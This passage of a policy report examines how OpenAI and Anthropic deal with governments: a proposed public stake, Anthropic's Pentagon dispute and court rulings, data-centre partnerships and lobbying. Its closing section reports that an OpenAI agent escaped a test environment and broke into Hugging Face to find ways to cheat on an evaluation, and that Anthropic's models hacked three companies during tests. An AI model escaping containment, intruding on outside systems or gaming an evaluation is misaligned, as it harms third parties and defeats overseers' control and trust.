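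In June, OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public as early as September, which gave it a further reason to want friendly officials. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Reuters that a government stake before the listing could ease investors' worries about American regulation. He also expected other countries to demand similar stakes before they let the company sell to their citizens. OpenAI has since delayed the listing, and no progress on the 5 percent stake has become public. This fits the idea that the listing made the offer urgent, but the administration may instead have lost interest.

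An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favour with the administration. But OpenAI also asked that other companies match it. If only OpenAI gave shares, the government would profit when OpenAI beat its competitors. If every lab gave 5 percent, officials would have no financial reason to prefer OpenAI, but they would gain from lighter treatment of the whole industry. The request therefore counts against the theory that OpenAI wanted an advantage over its rivals, but it is compatible with a wish for weaker regulation, and also with a simpler concern that OpenAI's investors should not pay alone.

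Anthropic's fund shows that a company can set shares aside without waiting for Congress or its competitors. OpenAI's reported plan depends on both, so the company can take credit for the idea long before it has to give up any shares. But a company cannot easily pay every citizen by itself, and a fund run by the state would be more accountable than one run by the donor.

### When the regulator owns shares

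The government would have a conflict of interest if it owned part of a company whose models it might have to restrict. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told NOTUS that the government might become less willing to enforce safety rules, because enforcement could reduce the value of its investment.

The sums are large compared with what the government spends on oversight. If officials delayed a dangerous model and investors marked OpenAI down by 1 percent, the public's 5 percent stake would lose $625 million at November's valuation, about 40 times CAISI's yearly budget. Owning shares would also give the government a reason to rescue OpenAI if it ran out of money, and the company still spends more than it earns.

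A shareholding would give the government a more visible interest in a company's success than corporate tax does. The government already takes 21 percent of a company's taxable profit, which is more than a 5 percent shareholder could claim, and it still regulates profitable companies. But the tax applies to every company, and few people notice how much any one of them pays. A shareholding has a price that changes daily, and politicians can boast about it. By June 2026 Intel's shares had roughly quadrupled, and the White House called the deal a "direct windfall for American taxpayers". An administration that takes credit for a rising share price will find it harder to issue an order that makes the price fall.

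The US government already has a financial interest in some of the chip sales it regulates. Under a January 2026 rule, companies permitted to sell certain AI chips to China must give the government part of the proceeds, Mint reports. Officials who judge whether a sale would endanger national security therefore bring in money when they approve it. This doesn't prove that money has swayed a decision, but it shows that the government will accept this conflict of interest.

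Non-voting shares would solve only part of the problem. They would keep officials from directing OpenAI through shareholder votes. Similarly, the government has no seat on Intel's board, according to *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026). But the shares would still lose value if a regulator blocked a model, and they would not give the government the power to stop a harmful decision from inside the company, which Sanders sees as the main advantage of public ownership.

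An independent fund would further separate the shares from the regulators. The reported plan already includes a dedicated public fund, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake*. The law could require the fund's managers to ignore the government's other interests and forbid them to discuss the holdings with officials who test models. Trump Accounts, which Bessent prefers, would go further by making children the owners. But the Treasury hopes to enrol up to 60 million children, and their parents vote, so a safety order that lowered the value of AI shares could become unpopular with millions of families.

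The most effective protection would be for the fund to sell most of its AI shares and buy a broad mix of other assets, much as Alaska does with its oil money. Officials could then restrict OpenAI at little cost to the fund. OpenAI's April paper describes a diversified fund. But each sale would reduce the public's share in the future growth of AI, the main benefit OpenAI promises in its proposal.

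## Selling to the military, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The US government was buying from the AI labs before it considered owning shares in them. In 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought Anthropic over two limits the company had set on military use.

### From banning military work to seeking it

In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. In February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

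By July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each had a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. In the following months, all four also offered their models to civilian agencies almost free. OpenAI and Anthropic charged $1, and Google and xAI charged less than 50 cents.

The military contracts were small for companies of this size. Anthropic's was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. In August 2025 the company put its annualised revenue at more than $5 billion, so the contract made up at most 2 percent of sales. Google's parent company had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, and the full $200 million would be less than 0.1 percent of that.

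Direct payments therefore don't explain the effort, but the wider market might. Defence contractors also buy AI models, and they prefer tools that the Pentagon accepts. Anthropic told the court that losing its business with federal agencies and defence contractors could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had reason to give a high estimate because it was suing over those losses, but even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the contract's ceiling.

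Military work brings other advantages. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and a competitor without one would have to go through the same vetting. Its executives also got to know senior officials. A company that supplies the armed forces can present itself as a national asset, which might make officials more reluctant to harm it. It can also try to write limits into its contract where the law has none.

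### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic gave the Defense Department looser terms than its ordinary customers got, allowing foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking operations. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) lists weapons development as another permitted use. But the terms always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and fires without a human decision.

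These bans were only in the contract, so Anthropic had to trust the department to follow them. Anthropic can't see what the department asks Claude to do, and it can't change or switch off a model after delivering it.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform for AI tools. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses", and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. A more reliable model could resolve the first objection but not the second, which would require legislation from Congress.

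The US capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January made the dispute worse. An Anthropic executive, talking with a software supplier, questioned Claude's use in a military operation that press reports in the court record identify as the Maduro capture. The Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic tried to stop the use, and Amodei told the department that he had no objection to it. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, took the episode more seriously. Its majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) described a dispute that left the department uncertain whether Claude would work when needed.

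### The ultimatum

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that officials normally reserve for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the bans. These threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude was too dangerous to use and that the military could not do without it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

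At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months for the Defense Department and others to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. The Justice Department later retreated from this, telling the California court that contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

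Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. It relied on a memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. The memo called Anthropic a "hostile party". On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here."

### OpenAI's agreement

Late on February 27, Sam Altman announced a deal to put OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified network. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* reported that the deal contained the same two conditions over which Anthropic had lost its place. This is less clear from the contract passage that OpenAI published in *Our agreement with the Department of War*, which lets the department use the company's models "for all lawful purposes", the principle that Anthropic had rejected.

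OpenAI says it can still prevent its models from being used for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for making high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It relies partly on running the models only in the cloud, where it operates its own safety system and can update it.

| | Anthropic's terms before the dispute | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the contract allows | All but a list of banned uses | "All lawful purposes", consistent with law and safety protocols |
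| Control after delivery | None | OpenAI runs and updates the safety system |
| Can the company detect a breach? | No | Yes, according to OpenAI |

OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It has a good case on technical control. But the published clause favours officials if they want a lawful use that OpenAI opposes. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

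OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's main demand within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, as one would expect of a company that wanted the sale or feared similar treatment. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk, and asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*). This counts somewhat against the idea that OpenAI wanted to shut out a competitor, although it risked little by taking this position once the contract was signed.

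Anthropic's conduct is harder to explain as an attempt to win sales. Hegseth had told the company what would happen if it refused, and it refused anyway. Michael accused Anthropic of using the talks for publicity. Its stand may well have pleased some customers and employees, but Anthropic could hardly have counted on that being worth billions of dollars.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws at once, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. A 2010 law, known as Section 3252, protects national security systems from sabotage by an adversary. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) covers a wider range of suppliers.

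| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Whose interference counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the department acted, in the court's view | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, September 25, 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended Trump's order and Hegseth's designation in March and ruled against the government in August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Much of the evidence came from Michael's memo, which said the risk had grown as Anthropic became more hostile "through the press". She also pointed out that the department had worked with the same bans for two years and had given Anthropic high security clearance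 in that time.

In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war. The court's September ruling depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that the law was about malicious acts, but the majority said that a company that trains a model to refuse tasks manipulates how the model functions, whatever the company's intentions.

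The majority had little evidence that Claude might fail. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Claude's best-known refusals were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. But Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent.

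The ruling's reasoning also applies to the other leading labs, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI may be more exposed than Anthropic was, because it can change its safety system while the military is using the model. The department agreed to that arrangement and has no reason to object now, but if it has a dispute with OpenAI later, the ruling gives officials a powerful threat.

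Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 18 the government urged the judges to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

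At the start of December, the Pentagon could therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work. Civilian agencies could use Claude, because the FASCSA designation didn't cover them and Lin's injunction blocked the wider ban.

### Who should decide what the military may do

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither chose Anthropic's executives. If every supplier added its own rules, a commander might have to check several companies' terms before an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If they did, the fear of a veto had some basis, and a refusal during a battle could get people killed.

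This is a strong argument for buying from someone else, but a weaker one for punishing Anthropic. The company accepted that the department could switch suppliers and repeatedly offered to help it do so. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer said at the appeal hearing that the government could simply not buy Claude. The government's best reply is that Claude was also inside products it bought from other companies, so cancelling one contract would not have removed it. That could justify a ban on Claude in military work, but not Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic.

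"Lawful" is also a less demanding standard than it sounds. The department's own lawyers usually decide first whether a secret program is legal, and a court may never hear about it. A promise to obey the law also doesn't restrict new uses of technology that the law doesn't yet cover.

### Who could do without whom

The Pentagon found a replacement within hours, and in May 2026 made agreements with eight companies to use AI on its classified networks. But it couldn't remove Claude that quickly. It still used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Hegseth's order required Anthropic to keep supplying the department for up to six months.

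The government most needed Anthropic where no other company could match it. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it. The agency is part of the Defense Department, which was telling a court at the time that Anthropic endangered national security. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". Anthropic's usefulness did not protect it from export controls on its models in June.

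On November 20 Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk and that the department did not use Claude for "war activities". He said the company's terms forbade weapons development and battlefield management. That claim is hard to reconcile with RedState's account of what Anthropic allowed, or with the court's finding that Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions.

Anthropic has managed without the Pentagon so far. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering the day before Michael spoke. That is about 400 times the ceiling of its military contract. A small company that depended on government contracts could not have held out in the same way.

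Anthropic kept its limits, but they now bind only Anthropic. The Pentagon can ask another lab for what Claude's terms forbid, and if every lab refused, it could try to compel one under the Defense Production Act. If Congress banned using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, however, a contract for "all lawful uses" would exclude it no matter which company signed.

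## Data centres and partnerships with states

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and kept growing, but no lab can build a large data centre without a government's cooperation. Officials control building permits and, in many countries, the electricity grid, and a site abroad may need an American export licence for its chips. Electricity is often the hardest of these to get. Projects totalling about 2,300 gigawatts (GW) are waiting for grid connections in the United States, and a new AI campus can wait years for power, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

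Labs also want cheap capital, which a state can supply as an investor, lender or guarantor. In return they offer investment, jobs, domestic computing power and access to their models. Companies and politicians often announce these deals before they have settled the contracts, so announcements don't reliably show what either side must do.

### Stargate at the White House

President Trump announced Stargate, a new company that would build data centres for OpenAI, on January 21, 2025, his first full day in office. Sam Altman and the leaders of Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank stood beside him, according to Nolan's *What is the ‘Stargate’ AI project?* (2025). Trump endorsed the plan while the companies still had to finance it. He claimed that it would create more than 100,000 American jobs, according to S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure*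 (2025).

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) states that the new company "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years and that the partners were still finalising "definitive agreements", so the announcement did not oblige anyone to build. The initial funders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment fund owned by the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The US government was not an initial funder.

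By October 2025 OpenAI was calling the $500 billion a "commitment" and had named six American sites with nearly 7 GW of planned capacity. In March 2026 OpenAI and Oracle reportedly dropped a plan to expand their flagship site in Abilene, Texas, partly because of financing concerns, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*.

### The tax credit and the "backstop"

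In a letter to the White House science office on October 27, 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer proposed extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, AI servers and grid equipment (Lehane, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) puts the credit at 35 percent, so a company that spent $10 billion on an eligible data centre could get $3.5 billion back through the tax system.

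Lehane also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees, but these were for manufacturers and suppliers of materials and grid equipment, such as copper and transformers. His argument relied heavily on rivalry with China, which added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024 while the United States added 51 GW.

Nine days later OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, went further in an interview with the Wall Street Journal. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government 'backstop'* quotes her describing "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". She said this would make borrowing cheaper and let a company borrow more. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for investment in chips, she answered "Exactly". The same day, she wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments.

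Altman was more emphatic the next day, writing, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters" (The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*). He confirmed talks about guarantees for chip factories but said OpenAI had not formally applied for any financing (Reuters' *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers* (2025)). David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, and Altman said that if OpenAI made mistakes it could not fix, "we should fail" (techpartner.news' *OpenAI does not 'want government guarantees' for massive AI data center buildout*). On Friday he repeated the request for the tax credit (Business Day's *OpenAI's Altman pushes US for wider Chips Act credit* (2025)).

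Altman's denial is consistent with the October letter, which requested no guarantees for data centres, but is harder to reconcile with Friar's interview. Senator Warren's office (2026) also points to a March 2025 letter in which OpenAI advocated "tax credits, loans, and other vehicles" for companies building AI infrastructure. If the government lends money to a company that fails, taxpayers lose money much as they would under a guarantee.

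Elizabeth Warren (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the White House in November 2025 whether it was planning any such support. She suspected OpenAI of entangling itself with the government and the economy so that officials would have to rescue it. There is little evidence that OpenAI did this deliberately, but officials may feel obliged to rescue a company even if it never planned for that.

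### How a guarantee moves a loss

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company borrows $10 billion for one year. Lenders can earn 4 percent on safe government bonds, so they want to receive $10.4 billion on average. They believe that the company has a 10 percent chance of failing, and that they would then recover only $5 billion. If *R* is the repayment they demand, in billions of dollars, then

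0.9 × *R* + 0.1 × 5 = 10.4.

This gives *R* = 11, or an interest rate of 10 percent. If the state guarantees the loan, lenders get their money either way and accept 4 percent, which saves the company $600 million in interest. But if the company fails, taxpayers must pay the lenders $10.4 billion and can recover only $5 billion. They lose $5.4 billion in one case out of ten, or $540 million on average. The state could charge the company a $540 million fee for the guarantee, but then the company would save very little.

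Friar's other point was that a guarantee lets a company borrow more. Take a $10 billion data centre that turns out to be worth only $5 billion, and ignore interest:

| | Without a guarantee | With a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Owners put in | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| Lenders put in | $6 billion | $9 billion |
| Owners lose | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| Lenders lose | $1 billion | nothing |
| Taxpayers lose | nothing | $4 billion |

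If the data centre succeeds, its owners keep the profit in both cases, although with the guarantee they risked a quarter as much. (Congress made a related promise to the nuclear industry when it agreed to cover some of the damages from accidents.)

A tax credit costs taxpayers money even if the company does well. At 35 percent, the credit on a $10 billion data centre would cost $3.5 billion, more than six times the average cost of the guarantee in the first example. The guarantee would cost more on average only if the company's chance of failure exceeded about 65 percent. OpenAI therefore disowned the guarantee, which may have been the cheaper subsidy, and kept asking for the tax credit. A guarantee can still be worse for the public in a crisis, because several AI companies might fail at once and leave the state with all their debts.

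### OpenAI for Countries and the Emirates

In May 2025 OpenAI began offering Stargate to other governments through its OpenAI for Countries programme. It offered to help each country build data centres on its own soil and to provide a customised ChatGPT for its citizens (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI wanted ten partnerships in the initial phase. It coordinates these deals with the US government, which has its own interest in keeping other countries on American rather than Chinese technology.

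The UAE was the first state to partner with OpenAI, a week after Trump visited. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a 1 GW group of data centres in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts (MW) due in 2026. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. In exchange, the UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's American sites, "dollar-for-dollar" according to Fox Business' *Trump enlists OpenAI to help launch first installment of Stargate Project*.

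The Emirates had money and energy but needed American permission to import advanced chips, which Washington had restricted because of the country's ties to China. Silicon UK's *UAE 'Stargate' Data Centre To Begin Operation 2026* reported a preliminary deal for 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies. By one estimate, the data centre's first 200 MW would hold about 100,000 chips, equal to G42's annual share. Critics in Washington feared Chinese companies would get access to the chips, physically or over the internet.

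The Emirati state can provide power faster than most states. State-backed companies plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together, and two utilities are building a 1 GW gas plant specifically for data centres. Stargate UAE will need that help, because at full load the 1 GW project would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres do today.

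American export law is the most clearly binding part of the arrangement, since a supplier that ships restricted chips without a licence can face penalties. *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch*, from the promotional site UAE Preferred, reports that Washington has approved advanced chip exports to G42. The partners' contracts are private, so outsiders can't tell what OpenAI would owe if it used less of the site than planned. The planned 5 GW capacity of the surrounding campus is still a goal.

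Builders had enclosed two 100 MW buildings and were installing equipment by August 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). The project's owners still expected to hand over this 200 MW, a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4 percent of the campus, by the end of the year. Everything beyond Stargate's 1 GW was still only planned, The National reported in late October. Iranian strikes had damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March, and the government was reworking the campus into a network of smaller sites with air defences. Each extra site needs its own grid connection and cooling, so the changes will raise the cost.

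The cost of Stargate UAE is already uncertain. The UAE's AI minister put it above $30 billion in January (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). OpenAI's American plan works out at $50 billion per gigawatt, so the minister's figure probably leaves out most of the chips.

Abu Dhabi's state companies also became larger customers in November 2026, when the national oil company, ADNOC, signed a multi-year agreement with OpenAI and G42 to use AI agents. These programs, which carry out tasks with little supervision, will help plan oilfields and forecast crude prices, and people will oversee the important decisions (Gulf News' *ADNOC tasks OpenAI agents with valuing every oil barrel*). ADNOC had already given ChatGPT to more than 40,000 employees.

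The Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* reports that ADNOC's agreement was one of four that month. The others included a deal with the state investor Mubadala to use AI to choose investments, and a five-year pact between OpenAI and a G42 company to spread AI through government, business and education. Abu Dhabi also said it wanted the world's first "AI-native" government, and so far has one pilot, which helps officials check whether food imports comply with the rules.

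MGX joined OpenAI's latest funding round in the same month. Abu Dhabi, a shareholder through MGX, already bears some of OpenAI's risks, which the US government had refused to take on.

### Britain's memoranda

Britain signed a memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July. The Anthropic memorandum led to a small project. According to Anthropic, the government chose the company to help build and pilot an assistant for its website, GOV.UK, that will at first help people find work and training.

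The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) covers public services, data centres and the exchange of information about security risks. It is "voluntary, not legally binding". On data centres, OpenAI is to help officials identify "potential routes" to the government's goals, and these routes "may include exploring" a role in special zones for AI construction.

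OpenAI announced Stargate UK that September with Nvidia and Nscale, a British data centre company. Nscale said only that OpenAI would "explore" using up to 8,000 chips at first, less than a tenth of the estimate for the first phase in the UAE. OpenAI paused the project in April 2026. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* found no construction or planning applications for new data centre capacity at Cobalt Park, the only site Nscale had named.

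OpenAI said it would go ahead with its paused UK Stargate project when "regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to The National's *OpenAI puts UK Stargate project on hold over energy costs* (2026). War with Iran had raised energy prices, and Britain depends heavily on gas for its electricity. The government had also just retreated from a plan to let AI companies train on copyrighted work without permission. Bill McCluggage, a former government technology official, told Computer Weekly that OpenAI might be using the pause to press for clearer support, and was becoming more careful before selling shares to the public. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the complaint about regulation "laughable" because other European countries had similar copyright problems.

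Energy is a credible reason, because other British projects have had energy problems too. In *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*, Ingham (2026) reports that Microsoft left Nscale's planned data centre in Loughton, near London, in October 2026, and that the site will not get grid power until the 2030s.

### Do these deals make regulation harder?

A company has the most bargaining power before it builds, when it can still take its money to another country. The British pause shows how a company can use that power, but also that the power has limits, since the government had changed its copyright plans despite its memorandum with OpenAI. Once a data centre is built, the company can't move it, and the government can impose new conditions with less risk of losing the investment. The company regains some power when the chips age and it must decide whether to replace them.

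A government's dependence on an AI lab may matter more than the data centres the lab builds there. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggests that officials who rely on OpenAI's tools may favour the company in policy decisions. Britain can still buy from Anthropic or Google, which limits this risk. Abu Dhabi has closer ties to OpenAI as an investor, host and customer, so a strict rule that hurt the company would also hurt the emirate's own businesses.

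A government that guarantees a data centre's debt may have to pay if a safety order closes the centre, which creates a conflict of interest much like the one that owning shares in OpenAI would create. But a government can also attach conditions before it pays. A commentary in Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism*, urged Congress to require measurable public benefits in return for any support. Washington could similarly use chip licences to demand better security or safety testing with each new shipment.

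Many of the burdens fall on people who have no part in these negotiations. The same commentary warned of higher electricity bills and overloaded grids, although OpenAI says it designs its data centres to use less power when demand peaks. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, voted against rezoning farmland for a data centre that OpenAI later announced as a Stargate site. The developer sued, the township settled within weeks, and the project went ahead.

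In his October letter, Lehane asked for faster reviews under federal clean air and water laws, and for Congress to give federal regulators more power to approve transmission lines over a state's objections. These changes would further reduce the bargaining power that states and towns have over AI companies, though they don't concern the safety of AI models.

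## Lobbying for and against binding rules

OpenAI wanted the federal government to override the states on AI models as well as power lines, and in March 2025 it asked the Trump administration for relief from state AI laws. Eighteen months later, it was endorsing state AI bills and asking Congress for mandatory safety rules. Anthropic's position changed less because it had already backed a binding state law in 2025.

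The table sets what the two labs said in public beside what they did about the actual texts.

| Date | Text at issue | Public position | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | EU AI Act | OpenAI's Sam Altman asks the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models | OpenAI had lobbied the EU for lighter treatment of general-purpose models |
| August 2024 | California's SB 1047 | OpenAI says such rules should be federal | OpenAI opposes the bill; Anthropic seeks amendments, then cautiously favours it |
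| March 2025 | Federal AI Action Plan | OpenAI offers to work with federal testers | It asks for relief from state laws in return |
| June 2025 | Ten-year freeze on state AI laws | Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls the freeze too blunt | He asks for a federal transparency standard instead |
| August to September 2025 | California's SB 53 | OpenAI asks for "harmonized" rules | It lobbies against the bill; Anthropic endorses it |
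| June to July 2026 | House draft that would freeze some state laws | OpenAI publishes a blueprint for federal safety rules | It calls many of the draft's provisions worthy of support |
| September 9, 2026 | Four California bills | OpenAI calls for mandatory national rules | It endorses the bills after legislators have passed them |
| September 12, 2026 | None | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Anthropic agrees to host outside evaluators |
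| November 2026 | FRONTIER Act, revised | OpenAI had said it expected to support a bill that raises the safety bar | Its September call did not name this bill |

### Licences, SB 1047 and the push against state laws

A month after Altman proposed licences, TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022, arguing that GPT-3, its model at the time, was not a high-risk system under the planned AI Act. The two positions can be reconciled, since Altman wanted licences only for models above some level of ability. But he proposed strict rules to legislators who had no bill before them, whereas the EU was already considering a bill when OpenAI asked for lenient ones.

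SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI warned that it would drive companies out of California. Elon Musk supported it, although it would have applied to his company xAI.

Anthropic wanted legislators to drop a proposed new regulator and to stop the state from penalising unsafe practices before any harm occurred. Legislators made most of these changes, and Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Its conduct is mixed evidence of whether it sincerely feared the danger, because it weakened the bill's enforcement but accepted liability for a catastrophe when its largest competitor would not.

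In a March 2025 proposal to the White House, OpenAI offered to collaborate with the government in exchange for regulatory relief, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). Google also asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models. House Republicans then put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

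The industry's main argument for preemption is that a company can't comply with fifty sets of rules. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. That count covers AI legislation of every kind. Only three states have enacted safety rules for frontier developers, and those rules are similar. CCIA also estimates that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that CCIA assumes would follow.

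OpenAI (2025) asked California's governor to treat a company as compliant with state requirements if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI, or had signed the EU's Code of Practice. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, so a company could have met its legal duties through a commitment it could later withdraw. Legislators gave OpenAI much less in SB 53, which lets the state accept compliance with equivalent federal rules only for incident reporting.

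Labs and their allies also used legal action. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and Colorado replaced it with a weaker law before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast. During its lawsuit with Musk, OpenAI served subpoenas on several nonprofits, including Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had targeted more nonprofits than people had realised. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics, but responding to a subpoena leaves a small group with less time and money for campaigning.

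Sometimes the White House itself lobbied against binding rules. In February 2026 it told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill in the state, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. The bill, written by the Republican Doug Fiefia, had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate.

### The break-ins of July 2026

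In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent was using two OpenAI models, one of them an unreleased prototype. The models were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. Five days later OpenAI took responsibility and admitted that it had deliberately left safeguards off during the test.

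On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. It said this happened because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. That summer, lab employees also signed a public letter asking for slower AI development.

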